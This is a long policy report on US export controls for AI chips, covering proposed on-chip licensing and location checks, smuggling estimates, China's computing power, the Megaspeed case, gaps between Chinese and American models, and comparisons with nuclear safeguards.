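| Needs research and development | Tamper-resistant counting of operations, off-switches, hardware-enforced licences |
| Speculative | On-chip limits on networking, training runs that several governments must approve |

Nvidia's H100 chip can already send a signed report of its identity and software, a process called attestation. Nvidia fuses secret keys into the chip during manufacture, and the chip accepts only firmware that Nvidia has signed when it starts. Nvidia designed this system for cloud customers who share machines with strangers, and it doesn't protect the chip from an owner who can take it apart.

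The H100 also has counters that record its operations. In principle, a chip could use them to stop or slow down when it reached a limit. But Nvidia designed the counters for finding faults, and someone who controls the firmware can access them, so Ansari thinks they would work much better for checking on cooperative cloud companies than on smugglers.

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes "offline licensing", in which a regulator issues a signed licence that allows a chip a certain amount of use. The chip checks the signature, adds the allowance to its memory and subtracts what it uses. When the allowance runs out, the chip slows down drastically until the owner installs another licence. In one version that Ansari describes, the chip would fall to 1 percent of its normal performance. The owner can install the licence from a file, so the chip doesn't have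 to stay online. If the chip turned up in China, the regulator would refuse to renew its licence.

Petrie thinks a firmware update could add a basic licensing system to existing chips within a year, if the chips have three common security features: they must reject unsigned firmware, block a return to older firmware that lacks the licensing code, and keep a protected record of the allowance when the power is off. The update would not help with chips whose owners never install it.

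New hardware could resist tampering better. One design that Ansari discusses puts thousands of tiny locks across the chip, each of which stops an essential circuit when its licence expires. Ten thousand locks of 40,000 transistors each would take up about 0.5 percent of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Ansari suspects that the locks would have to be larger, because the design leaves too little room for defences against attackers who measure a chip's power use or disturb its voltage. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes a separate security processor in a sealed enclosure. The processor could check the chip's activity against agreed rules and destroy its own keys if someone broke in.

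Ansari cites an estimate that chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop such hardware, and that it would take another four years to spread widely enough. Even then, a state with an advanced laboratory could probably break into a single chip. Breaking into thousands would be far harder, so the locks could still make large-scale smuggling unattractive. A state that secretly altered the design or sabotaged production would be a more serious threat, because one change could affect every chip.

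### Objections from makers and buyers

Any feature that lets an outsider disable a chip also gives hackers a target. Nvidia argued in August 2025 that built-in kill switches would be a gift to hackers and hostile states. It cited the Clipper chip, an encryption device that gave officials a way to read users' messages. The American government promoted the chip in 1993, but a researcher found a serious flaw in it in 1994, and the project failed. More recently, researchers have repeatedly broken into the protected areas of Intel's processors.

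This is a strong argument against off-switches, because someone who stole the licensing key might be able to shut down data centres across a whole country. It is weaker against location checks, because a hacker who compromised them could learn where chips were or fake their answers, but would need another flaw to stop the chips working. In 2025 Foster wanted a law that would also prevent unlicensed chips from starting up, Reuters reported. The draft of the Chip Security Act discussed in CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* was milder. It excluded consumer hardware, barred features that would weaken cybersecurity or disable a chip without due process, and left more intrusive measures for later study.

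Buyers may also stop trusting American chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. The trade association that wrote to Congress in September 2026 worried that customers elsewhere might lose trust too.

Petrie replies that licensing could increase sales, because manufacturers might be allowed to supply customers whom export rules now exclude. A Malaysian data centre might well accept location checks in return for faster approval. A government seems less likely to let Washington switch off the chips that run its banks or armed forces. Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring approval from a majority of a group of governments, but nobody has worked out the details. Ansari considers this a political problem that better engineering can't solve.

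Surveillance is also a concern, because a registry of every exported AI chip would show the American government, and anyone who stole a copy, where other countries keep their computing power. Audits of cloud customers reveal even more, since a rival could use them to estimate when a company was training its next model. A location check reveals only a chip's identity and rough distance, not the work it is doing, and the Center for AI Safety says that chips already transmit data on their temperature and power use.

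### Who would do the checking?

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had a budget of about $191 million in 2025 and fewer than 600 staff, who deal with everything from machine tools to missile parts. It reportedly had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the 2027 fiscal year. Avellar and Grunewald think even this would leave BIS short of resources, partly because its technology is outdated.

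They therefore favour methods that companies can carry out and computers can largely process. Exporters would upload their documents to a BIS website, and software would look for missing or contradictory entries. Signal delays would provide a routine check on location. BIS would send inspectors only to sites that were high-risk or where something looked wrong.

Private auditors accredited by BIS could do much of the remaining work by inspecting data centres and reviewing customer checks. No such system exists for chip exports, although the January 2026 rule already relies on independent American laboratories to test chips before they go to China. BIS could add auditors faster than it could add staff, and could make an audit a condition of an export licence.

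If exporters chose and paid the auditors, the auditors would have a reason to be lenient. Financial auditing has the same problem. EY approved the accounts of the German payments company Wirecard for years before €1.9 billion turned out to be missing in 2020. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could reduce the risk by assigning auditors itself, withdrawing accreditation from careless ones and reinspecting some of the sites that auditors had passed.

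## Have the controls limited the AI capabilities they target?

American officials have given several reasons for controlling AI chips, and the controls could serve one of them well and another badly.

One aim of the controls is to slow the development of China's most advanced models. Analysts can't measure success directly because they can't observe how good those models would have been if Chinese labs could buy any chip they liked. Another aim is to deny AI to China's armed forces, but there is little public information about which systems those forces use. The broadest aim is to keep the United States ahead, which could happen without slowing China at all if American companies grew faster. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* accordingly treats chip controls as half of a strategy whose other half is industrial policy at home and partnerships abroad.

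### How much computing power does China have?

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts chips from every source up to about the end of 2025. It converts them to H100-equivalents by comparing each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers with the H100's.

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign makers | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
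| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | About 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The figure for legal purchases is the most reliable, because the sellers are public companies that report their sales. The figure for rented chips is the least reliable, because it comes from a simulation based on known projects, such as ByteDance's cluster with Oracle in the Malaysian state of Johor, plus an allowance for undiscovered ones.

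A second ChinaTalk analyst worked backwards from the computing power that China's models would need for training and daily use, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. These two rough estimates could agree by chance, but there is also an official figure to compare. According to an official Chinese speech from March 2026, cited in a reader comment on the article, the country had 1.59 million petaflops of AI computing power at the end of 2025. If that refers to 16-bit arithmetic, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million for chips inside China.

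So Chinese companies rented more than a third of the total computing power abroad, mostly legally at the time. Signal delays between China and a foreign data centre don't seem to prevent large training runs, although ChinaTalk doubts such runs are possible for that reason. Training needs fast connections among the chips themselves, and an engineer in Shanghai can easily wait a fraction of a second for a cluster in Johor to respond. China's own limits on sending user data abroad may be a bigger obstacle.

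By these figures, China had access to about 14 percent of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI's newer *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to count chips by where they end up. Since 2022, about 72 percent of AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips China makes itself.

Chinese production of AI chips is growing fast from a low base. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the largest Chinese maker, produced 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and will produce 1.5 million in 2026, equivalent to about 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Nvidia will sell about 5.9 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's output is therefore less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, and at most 6 percent within Epoch AI's range of uncertainty. The real gap is probably wider, because Huawei's software is less mature and its chips achieve less of their rated speed.

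The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* had earlier considered a scenario in which Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025, double the highest public estimate at the time. It forecast that Huawei would still supply only about 4 or 5 percent as much computing power as Nvidia. Huawei apparently did make that many chips, and the forecast has held up because Nvidia grew too.

CSIS projected that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million accelerators and China about 4.6 million, without adjusting for differences in chip speed. It argues that such totals can mislead, because China needs only enough chips in one place for one lab to match the Americans. It thought China could already match the largest American training clusters of the time, which had around 100,000 chips, and possibly follow them to 300,000 or 500,000.

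The best-documented Chinese site falls short of that. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses satellite images, cooling equipment and company statements to estimate that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia holds 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, which is the largest in the world. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will reach 141,000 in early 2028. China may have bigger clusters that analysts haven't found, and CSIS expects it to hide some of them inside industrial sites such as aluminium smelters.

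### How analysts estimate smuggling

Of the AI chips in China, smuggled ones are the hardest to count. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled in by the end of 2025, with 90 percent confidence that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. Its central estimate is about 50 percent higher than ChinaTalk's, though the ranges overlap heavily.

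Epoch AI estimated chip smuggling into China in two ways, first from chips diverted out of the lawful supply chain and then from chips resold to Chinese buyers. For the first estimate, it added up the cases in indictments and press investigations, which total almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered that figure to account for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have arrived, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling, reaching 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the likely number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each one sells in a year and added some for buyers who arrange their own imports, reaching 700,000. Its final estimate combines the two.

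Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling depends heavily on a guess that investigators have found about a quarter of it. Epoch AI based this guess partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and considers anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible. The known cases imply eight times as much smuggling if investigators have found 10 percent of it as they do if investigators have found 80 percent.

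A single new case can also change the estimates substantially. When American prosecutors charged men linked to Super Micro over $2.5 billion worth of servers, ChinaTalk's central estimate for smuggling in 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 chips. For 2024, CNAS (2025), an American think tank, had estimated about 140,000 smuggled chips but thought the number could be from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

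Trade statistics provide a partial check on allegations of smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap of about $3 billion is consistent with large-scale smuggling but doesn't prove it, because customs offices also classify and value goods differently.

The smuggled quantities are small compared with the American stock. Epoch AI's central estimate is about 3 percent of the world total, roughly what one American lab, xAI, had at the time, but it is about a third of China's total. Smuggling has therefore done more to weaken the attempt to slow China than to threaten the American lead.

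### The Megaspeed investigation

The second-largest case on Epoch AI's list concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company founded in 2023. According to press reports quoted by Epoch AI, the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 or so may have gone to China, or they may have been in storage or in transit. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none were diverted.

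American officials gave their own chronology on 17 November in the US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026). The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American agents and Singaporean police inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The statement contains no finding that Megaspeed broke the law.

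The Commerce Department had paused its own inquiry into Megaspeed at the Justice Department's request, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026). House Democrats suspect that officials mishandled the case. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that the Democrats asked for records on whether Nvidia had contacted the investigators. The Justice Department's statement did not accuse Nvidia or Commerce officials of wrongdoing.

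The first charges that mention Megaspeed's alleged role came on 8 December. The US Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) names Shuwei Shao, a Chinese national, as a new defendant in the Super Micro case. Prosecutors allege that he and two men charged in March diverted servers to China, partly on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports allegations that Shao used his own companies to hide who was ordering the servers, and that the conspirators showed American inspectors replicas after the real servers had left for China. Some of the customers allegedly had ties to the Chinese military, and one of Shao's companies is said to develop parts for missiles and radar.

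The defendants are three men, not Megaspeed, and no court has ruled on the allegations. If the allegations are true, Epoch AI may have counted some servers twice, because it treated Super Micro and Megaspeed as separate cases. Together, the two cases make up about 250,000 of the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents in its estimate.

### What Chinese models show

The Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible parts of websites, in tests by the evaluator Arena. It also ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 for text and cost 40 percent less. Until then, American officials had been reassured by estimates that China was six to 12 months behind.

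Eight days later a different test gave a very different result. UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American government bodies that evaluate AI models, measured how well Kimi K3 could turn software flaws into working attacks. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places it significantly below the newest frontier models. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports an overall score of 32.2 percent for Kimi K3 and an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models.

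Arena relies largely on people choosing the answer they prefer, whereas an attack on a computer either works or fails. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the uneven results. That is plausible because American models often refuse to write attacks. A model trained on their answers would therefore learn less about attacking computers than about building websites. Moonshot may also have given cyberattacks a low priority.

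Other measurements from 2026 disagree about the size of the gap, partly because they define it differently:

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| CAISI test of DeepSeek V4, April | About eight months behind |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, June | Chinese models 6 percent below American ones |
| Estimates that senators cited, November | Six to nine months behind |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, December | Reached an American model's level within 93 days |
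| Kimi K3.1 Pro on the Intelligence Index, December | 11 to 12 points below the top closed models |

The 6 percent gap reported in ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) was down from a range of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. Percentage gaps like this shrink automatically as models approach the maximum score. If an American model gets 90 questions out of 100 right and a Chinese one gets 85, the Chinese score is about 6 percent lower, but the Chinese model makes 50 percent more mistakes.

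EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that it took 93 days to match one particular American model, but the best American models had improved by then. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* bases its eight-month estimate on an aggregate of many tests. That estimate is a better guide to general ability, but it predates Kimi K3. A lag of several months still seems right for the best Chinese models overall, with near-parity on some popular tasks and a much larger gap on some difficult ones.

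### Did the controls fail, buy time or limit scale?

People who accept these measurements still draw opposite conclusions from them. It helps to ask what each conclusion would lead one to expect:

| Reading | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| The controls failed | Chinese models equal American ones in independent tests, whatever happens to the supply of chips |
| The controls bought months | A persistent lag that grows when chips become scarcer and shrinks when more get through |
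| The controls limit scale | Excellent Chinese models, but fewer copies running, fewer paying customers and less room for experiments |

Z.ai has built strong models and raised money despite being blacklisted since January 2025, which makes it the best example for those who think the controls failed. CAISI judged its GLM-5.2 to be probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and investors valued the company at $65 billion in July 2026, up from $7 billion when it went public in January. But CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 lagged behind the leading American models, which makes it hard to argue that the controls failed completely.

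The lag is consistent with the claim that the controls delayed Chinese AI by months, but it doesn't establish the cause. American labs have more money and were ahead before October 2022. Beijing has also caused some of the chip shortage. Forkast reports that in May 2026 Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to ten large Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, and that the deals then stalled because Chinese regulators had not cleared them.

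A change in supply would be a better test. Chinese companies may have to give up much of their rented capacity abroad once existing providers need licences in February 2027. If the controls limit AI capabilities, the lag should grow over the following year or two. If the rentals stop and the lag doesn't grow, the case for the controls will be much weaker.

Revenue figures offer some evidence that a chip shortage is limiting the scale of China's AI companies. The six leading ones earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, according to Epoch AI. A company short of chips can serve fewer customers, but low prices would also reduce revenue, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 was cheap. If computing power were the only constraint, Moonshot would probably charge more, unless investors were subsidising its customers or the model needed unusually little computing.

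Moonshot can also get around a chip shortage by publishing Kimi's weights. A bank in Brazil can then run the model on its own Nvidia chips instead of Moonshot's. This spreads the model but brings Moonshot little revenue and doesn't give Chinese researchers more chips for experiments.

The controls seem to have had some effect on both timing and scale, though the advantage in scale is easier to see. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that if the United States banned all AI chip exports to China in 2026 and nobody smuggled any, it would gain 31 times as much new computing power as China. The institute expected that lead to shrink sharply if Washington approved exports of the B30A, a less powerful version of Nvidia's Blackwell chip. CSIS expects scale to matter more for the best models too, once a single training run takes millions of chips and China can no longer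 assemble enough from smuggled, modified and domestic supplies.

### Military systems below the thresholds

In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) criticise American policy for assuming that the danger of an AI system depends mainly on how much computing power went into it. Large language models (LLMs) do need enormous amounts, but many weapons, including some that can hit a ship, do not.

Ukraine's forces use models with only millions of parameters, about a thousandth the size of the smallest LLMs. These models run on Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a small computer with roughly one fourteenth of an H200's power. Gupta and Reddie also cite Zhousidun, a dataset from China for training a program to find radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. Such a program is dangerous because of the labelled pictures it is trained on and its connection to a weapon. A cheap drone with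 a modest model can destroy equipment worth many times its price, and no threshold for training compute would cover that model.

They also argue that because officials never defined the harm they wanted to prevent, companies could turn a debate about security into a negotiation over sales. When the Commerce Department abandoned the Diffusion Rule, it discussed burdens on industry and relations with other countries, but not which weapons the rule would have prevented.

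Defenders of the controls can reply that compute thresholds were meant for frontier models and need to be combined with other rules, because much lower thresholds would catch too many harmless models, as Heim and colleagues accept. Frontier models also have their own military uses, such as attacking computer networks, where the American advantage over Kimi K3 looked largest. On this view, the existence of small dangerous models is not an argument against chip controls.

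This reply only partly defends the American policy, because Washington presented the October 2022 controls as a way to slow China's military modernisation. If that includes drones and anti-ship weapons, the chip thresholds were poorly suited to much of that goal. The criticism is milder than its title suggests. Gupta and Reddie would keep thresholds as long as officials update them based on evidence, and they don't claim that compute is irrelevant.

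Gupta and Reddie propose that testers get access to new chips and samples of large private datasets, build the most dangerous systems they can, and measure the results on tasks such as recognising targets. If a cluster of ordinary chips was enough for some dangerous task, the Commerce Department would change its thresholds. This would give officials much better information, but it would help them less if the tests showed that a small computer such as a Jetson was enough, since robot makers everywhere use such computers and no government could track them all. Gupta and Reddie also acknowledge that companies could shape the tests or train their systems to do well on them.

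For small military systems, rules based on the customer and the data look more promising than rules based on chip speed. A ban on supplying a maker of missile parts applies to chips of any speed, and existing export law can cover a private collection of labelled tank images. But neither rule would stop an army from collecting its own data, such as photographs of destroyers.

### How a fixed threshold loses its meaning

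Even for large models, the same amount of computing yields more ability every year, because developers find better ways to arrange a network, choose its data and adjust its weights. EA Crux Project's *Compute & Hardware* cites the usual estimate, from Epoch AI, that the computing needed for a given level of performance in language models halves about every eight months, with a 95 percent range of five to 14 months. The measurements end in 2023, and progress since then may have been faster.

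Training DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, would take about five months on 760 H100s, the most that a data centre can now provide to Chinese companies without a licence. At the estimated rate of progress, the computing power needed to train an equally good model halves three times in two years, so a lab that knew the latest methods could then train one on that cluster in about 19 days. Across the range of estimated rates, the time would run from less than a week to about 47 days.

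The United States could lower the threshold to keep up, but the threshold would then cover more and more ordinary businesses. A threshold meant to single out the world's best models has to rise, because those models take more computing each year, so officials can't serve both purposes with one fixed number.

The rate of progress also gives a rough idea of how far a shortage of chips should set a country back. The compute behind notable models has grown about fourfold a year. Better algorithms multiply its effect by about 2.8, so the effective compute of the best models grows about elevenfold a year. A country with less computing power but the same algorithms would then lag by:

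lag in years = ln(compute ratio) ÷ ln(yearly growth in effective compute)

The United States has received about seven times as much AI compute as China since 2022. At that ratio and with elevenfold yearly growth, China's lag is 0.8 years, or nearly ten months, which is close to what the government tests found. The calculation assumes that China's largest training run is also one-seventh the size of the largest US run, and CSIS may be right that China can do better by concentrating its chips. Nor does the calculation measure how much of the sevenfold gap is due to the controls. But it shows why a very large advantage in chips can produce a lead of only a few months.

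Inference also weakens thresholds. Many recent models give better answers when they compute for longer on each question, and none of that computing counts towards a limit on training. Measures of speed also understate the value of chips suited to inference, such as Nvidia's H20. Chinese companies legally bought about 1.5 million H20s. ChinaTalk counts these as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, although it considers an H20 arguably better than an H100 for running finished models. If the two were equal at that work, China's legally imported chips would be worth about 1.7 million H100s for inference, nearly four times their rated total. Labs now also use inference in training, for reinforcement learning.

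Training across several sites would undermine rules that assume one large cluster. CSIS reports that China is already doing some of this. *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, published by Introl, a company that installs data-centre equipment, describes a Chinese network that connects 40 cities and supposedly achieves 98 percent of the efficiency of a single data centre. The figure isn't very informative unless we know what the network trained, since a job that rarely exchanges data would run well over almost any connection. If the figure held for frontier training, China could combine many sites like Horinger, and inspectors looking for one enormous building could miss them.

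### Have the controls helped Chinese chipmakers?

Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to reach $12 billion in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* found that after official Nvidia exports paused, Huawei overtook Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China, at least by rated speed.

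The controls only partly explain the shift to Chinese chips. China was supporting its chip industry long before 2022, and Beijing's reluctance to let companies buy the H200 also sends customers to Huawei. Still, Chinese developers now have a strong reason to make their programs work on Chinese chips. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that these chips already run popular models and are beginning to be used for training.

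It is unclear how far Huawei's Ascend chips have progressed in training AI models. They reportedly did some of the training for DeepSeek V4, but Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* points out that "training" covers both the expensive initial run and much lighter work afterwards, and Huawei didn't specify which. DeepSeek's founder reportedly told investors that the company had about 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to about 4,000 Nvidia B-series chips.

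Other controls limit the Chinese chip production that the chip ban encourages. Huawei's main shortage is high-bandwidth memory, which Washington restricted in December 2024, and its manufacturer can't buy the most advanced lithography machines. Epoch AI estimates that half of Huawei's 2026 chips use a slower kind of memory, and about a third depend on foreign high-bandwidth memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. If Huawei could use only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

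Huawei can't make many more chips however many orders it receives, which weakens the argument that selling Nvidia chips to China would hold Huawei back, at least for now. An H200 sold to Alibaba would mostly add to China's computing power. The argument will be stronger when Chinese memory becomes plentiful. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. In 2030, Huawei plans to introduce an AI chip with stacked layers of circuits, which would let it fit in more transistors without the lithography machines it can't buy.

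## How far does the comparison with nuclear materials hold?

A limit on computing power becomes much less meaningful within a few years, whereas nuclear inspectors still use reference quantities for uranium and plutonium that date from 1980 or earlier. Several proposals for controlling AI chips nevertheless borrow from nuclear controls, which have helped keep the number of nuclear-armed states to nine.

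### How nuclear safeguards work

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, most of the world's countries promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, they get access to nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, and the five states that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) undertake to pursue disarmament. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body in Vienna, checks that countries keep their nuclear material out of weapons. It calls these checks safeguards. The IAEA had safeguards agreements in force with 191 states in mid-2025, and in 2024 it carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 facilities and other locations.

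The safeguards glossary of the IAEA sets out the method. A state first declares its nuclear plants, including their layout, and the material in them. Each plant then keeps accounts, much as a bank does:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40 and ships 30, it should have 110 left. If inspectors find 109, one kilogram is unaccounted for. Inspectors can count sealed fuel rods, but a plant that handles powders and liquids always has some discrepancy, because measurements are imprecise and material sticks to the pipes.

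Inspectors compare the accounts with the state's reports, count or weigh the material, and take samples. Between visits, cameras monitor the plant and seals on containers show whether anyone has opened them. A cheating state might falsify its records, borrow material from another plant for the day of the inspection, or put dummy fuel rods in place of missing ones. American prosecutors allege that smugglers in the Super Micro case similarly showed inspectors replica servers.

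The inspectors' benchmark is the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which the agency can't rule out that someone could make a bomb. It allows for losses in manufacture. The glossary also estimates how long a state would need to turn the material into metal bomb parts if it had already prepared everything else:

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts |
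|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7 to 10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium oxide | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 to 3 weeks |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1 to 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months |

Uranium-235 is the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. It makes up less than 1 percent of natural uranium, and enrichment raises that share. The International Atomic Energy Agency classifies uranium as highly enriched when the share reaches 20 percent.

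The quantities and times determine how often inspectors must visit. For highly enriched uranium, the IAEA (2025) aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity within a month. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, stresses that this quantity is neither the minimum needed for a bomb nor a precise estimate. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium, half the IAEA's 8 kilograms. If the IAEA adopted the lower figure, it would need to inspect about twice as often, which it can't easily afford. The benchmark therefore depends on budgets as well as physics. Measurement error also limits what accounting can detect. A plant that processes 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 percent could have 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, unaccounted for without any theft.

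Accounting also can't reveal an undeclared plant. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had secretly worked on enrichment while they were checking its declared sites. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that gives inspectors access to more places and more information, such as details of uranium mines. It is meant to help them check that a declaration is complete as well as correct.

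Exporting countries also impose their own controls. The Zangger Committee, which began meeting in 1971, drew up a "trigger list" of materials and equipment that members export only if the recipient puts the nuclear material involved under safeguards. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose guidelines date from 1978, also covers dual-use goods and related technology, and asks buyers not to pass items on without permission.

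Nearly all countries accept full safeguards, apart from the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* notes that the five accept checks only at selected facilities, while India, Israel and Pakistan accept them only on particular items. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

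Iran is the most serious current failure of nuclear safeguards. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent when Israel attacked its nuclear sites on 13 June 2025. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kilograms of it. At 60 percent, the stock would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. Because Iran has since kept inspectors away from the damaged sites, the agency no longer knows where the uranium is. It could draw no conclusion for 2025 about the material it couldn't check, according to the UK Government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is* (2026) reports that the agency also doesn't know the exact location of an enrichment plant that Iran told it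 about just before the attack.

### The case for treating chips like uranium

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose "to treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang headed the data company Scale AI at the time. They want governments to know where every high-end chip is and to keep these chips from terrorists and small pariah states.

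Under a plan called compute security, sales of high-end chips would need a licence, though buyers with a good record could be exempt if they reported every resale or move. Officials would rely on site visits and on tamper-evident cameras of the kind nuclear inspectors use. They would also check the disposal of old chips, so that nobody could declare them broken and quietly resell them. Chips have one advantage over uranium, because engineers can build location checks and off-switches into them.

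Hendrycks and colleagues argue that computing power largely determines what an AI system can do, much as the amount of nuclear material affects the force of a bomb. They cite a correlation of over 95 percent between the computing power used for a model and its performance on standard tests. This correlation is good evidence that computing power matters, but an inspector couldn't use it to determine how many chips are dangerous.

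The proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues to track chips like nuclear material differs from current American policy, which mainly targets China. They expect the superpowers to restrain each other by threatening to sabotage any AI project that seems likely to give one of them dominance. They hope that if the United States tracks its chips this way, China will do the same, since neither country gains if terrorists get them. The precedent is the American programme that helped Russia secure its nuclear and chemical weapons material after the Soviet Union collapsed.

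Sastry and colleagues compare the two more carefully in an appendix. Miners dig up uranium ore, plants refine and enrich it, and the result can fuel a reactor or a bomb. Similarly, factories make chips, and developers use them to train models that can do good or harm. Both processes are slow and expensive, and outsiders can monitor them at several stages. But an AI chip does the processing, so it is more like a centrifuge, the spinning machine that enriches uranium, than like the uranium itself. A data centre corresponds to an enrichment plant.

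This correction matters because a centrifuge's owner can use it repeatedly and move it to a secret site. The IAEA lost access to Iran's centrifuge workshops in February 2021 and can no longer say how many machines the country has. Keeping track of chips may therefore be more like keeping track of centrifuges than like weighing uranium.

### Comparing the two point by point

| | Nuclear material | AI chips |
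|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | Ore is fairly common, bomb material is rare | About 1 in 400,000 chips made in 2022 |
| Production bottleneck | Enrichment, or extracting plutonium from used fuel | A few firms, and only one at some steps |
| Detectability | Gives off radiation and leaves traces | Inert in a crate, but uses much power when running |
| Civilian use | Mostly fuel that needs more enrichment for a bomb | The same chips serve civilians and armies |
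| Durability | Thousands of years or more | Several years |
| Dangerous quantity | Same benchmarks since 1980 | Falls as training methods improve |

Chips compare most favorably with nuclear materials in how concentrated their production is. Sastry and colleagues cite a count of 6 to 59 manufacturers for each dual-use item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls. By contrast, a handful of governments can restrict the best AI chips, and the United States can do much of it alone. Chips are also easier to count than plutonium in liquid form, because each chip has a serial number and none is lost as residue in pipes.

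AI chips are harder to find than nuclear materials. A customs officer with a radiation detector has some chance of noticing smuggled uranium, but a crate of AI chips looks like any other computer equipment. Hendrycks and colleagues say that satellites can easily detect undeclared data centres. That seems too optimistic, because a data centre could be hidden inside an aluminium smelter, where high power use is normal.

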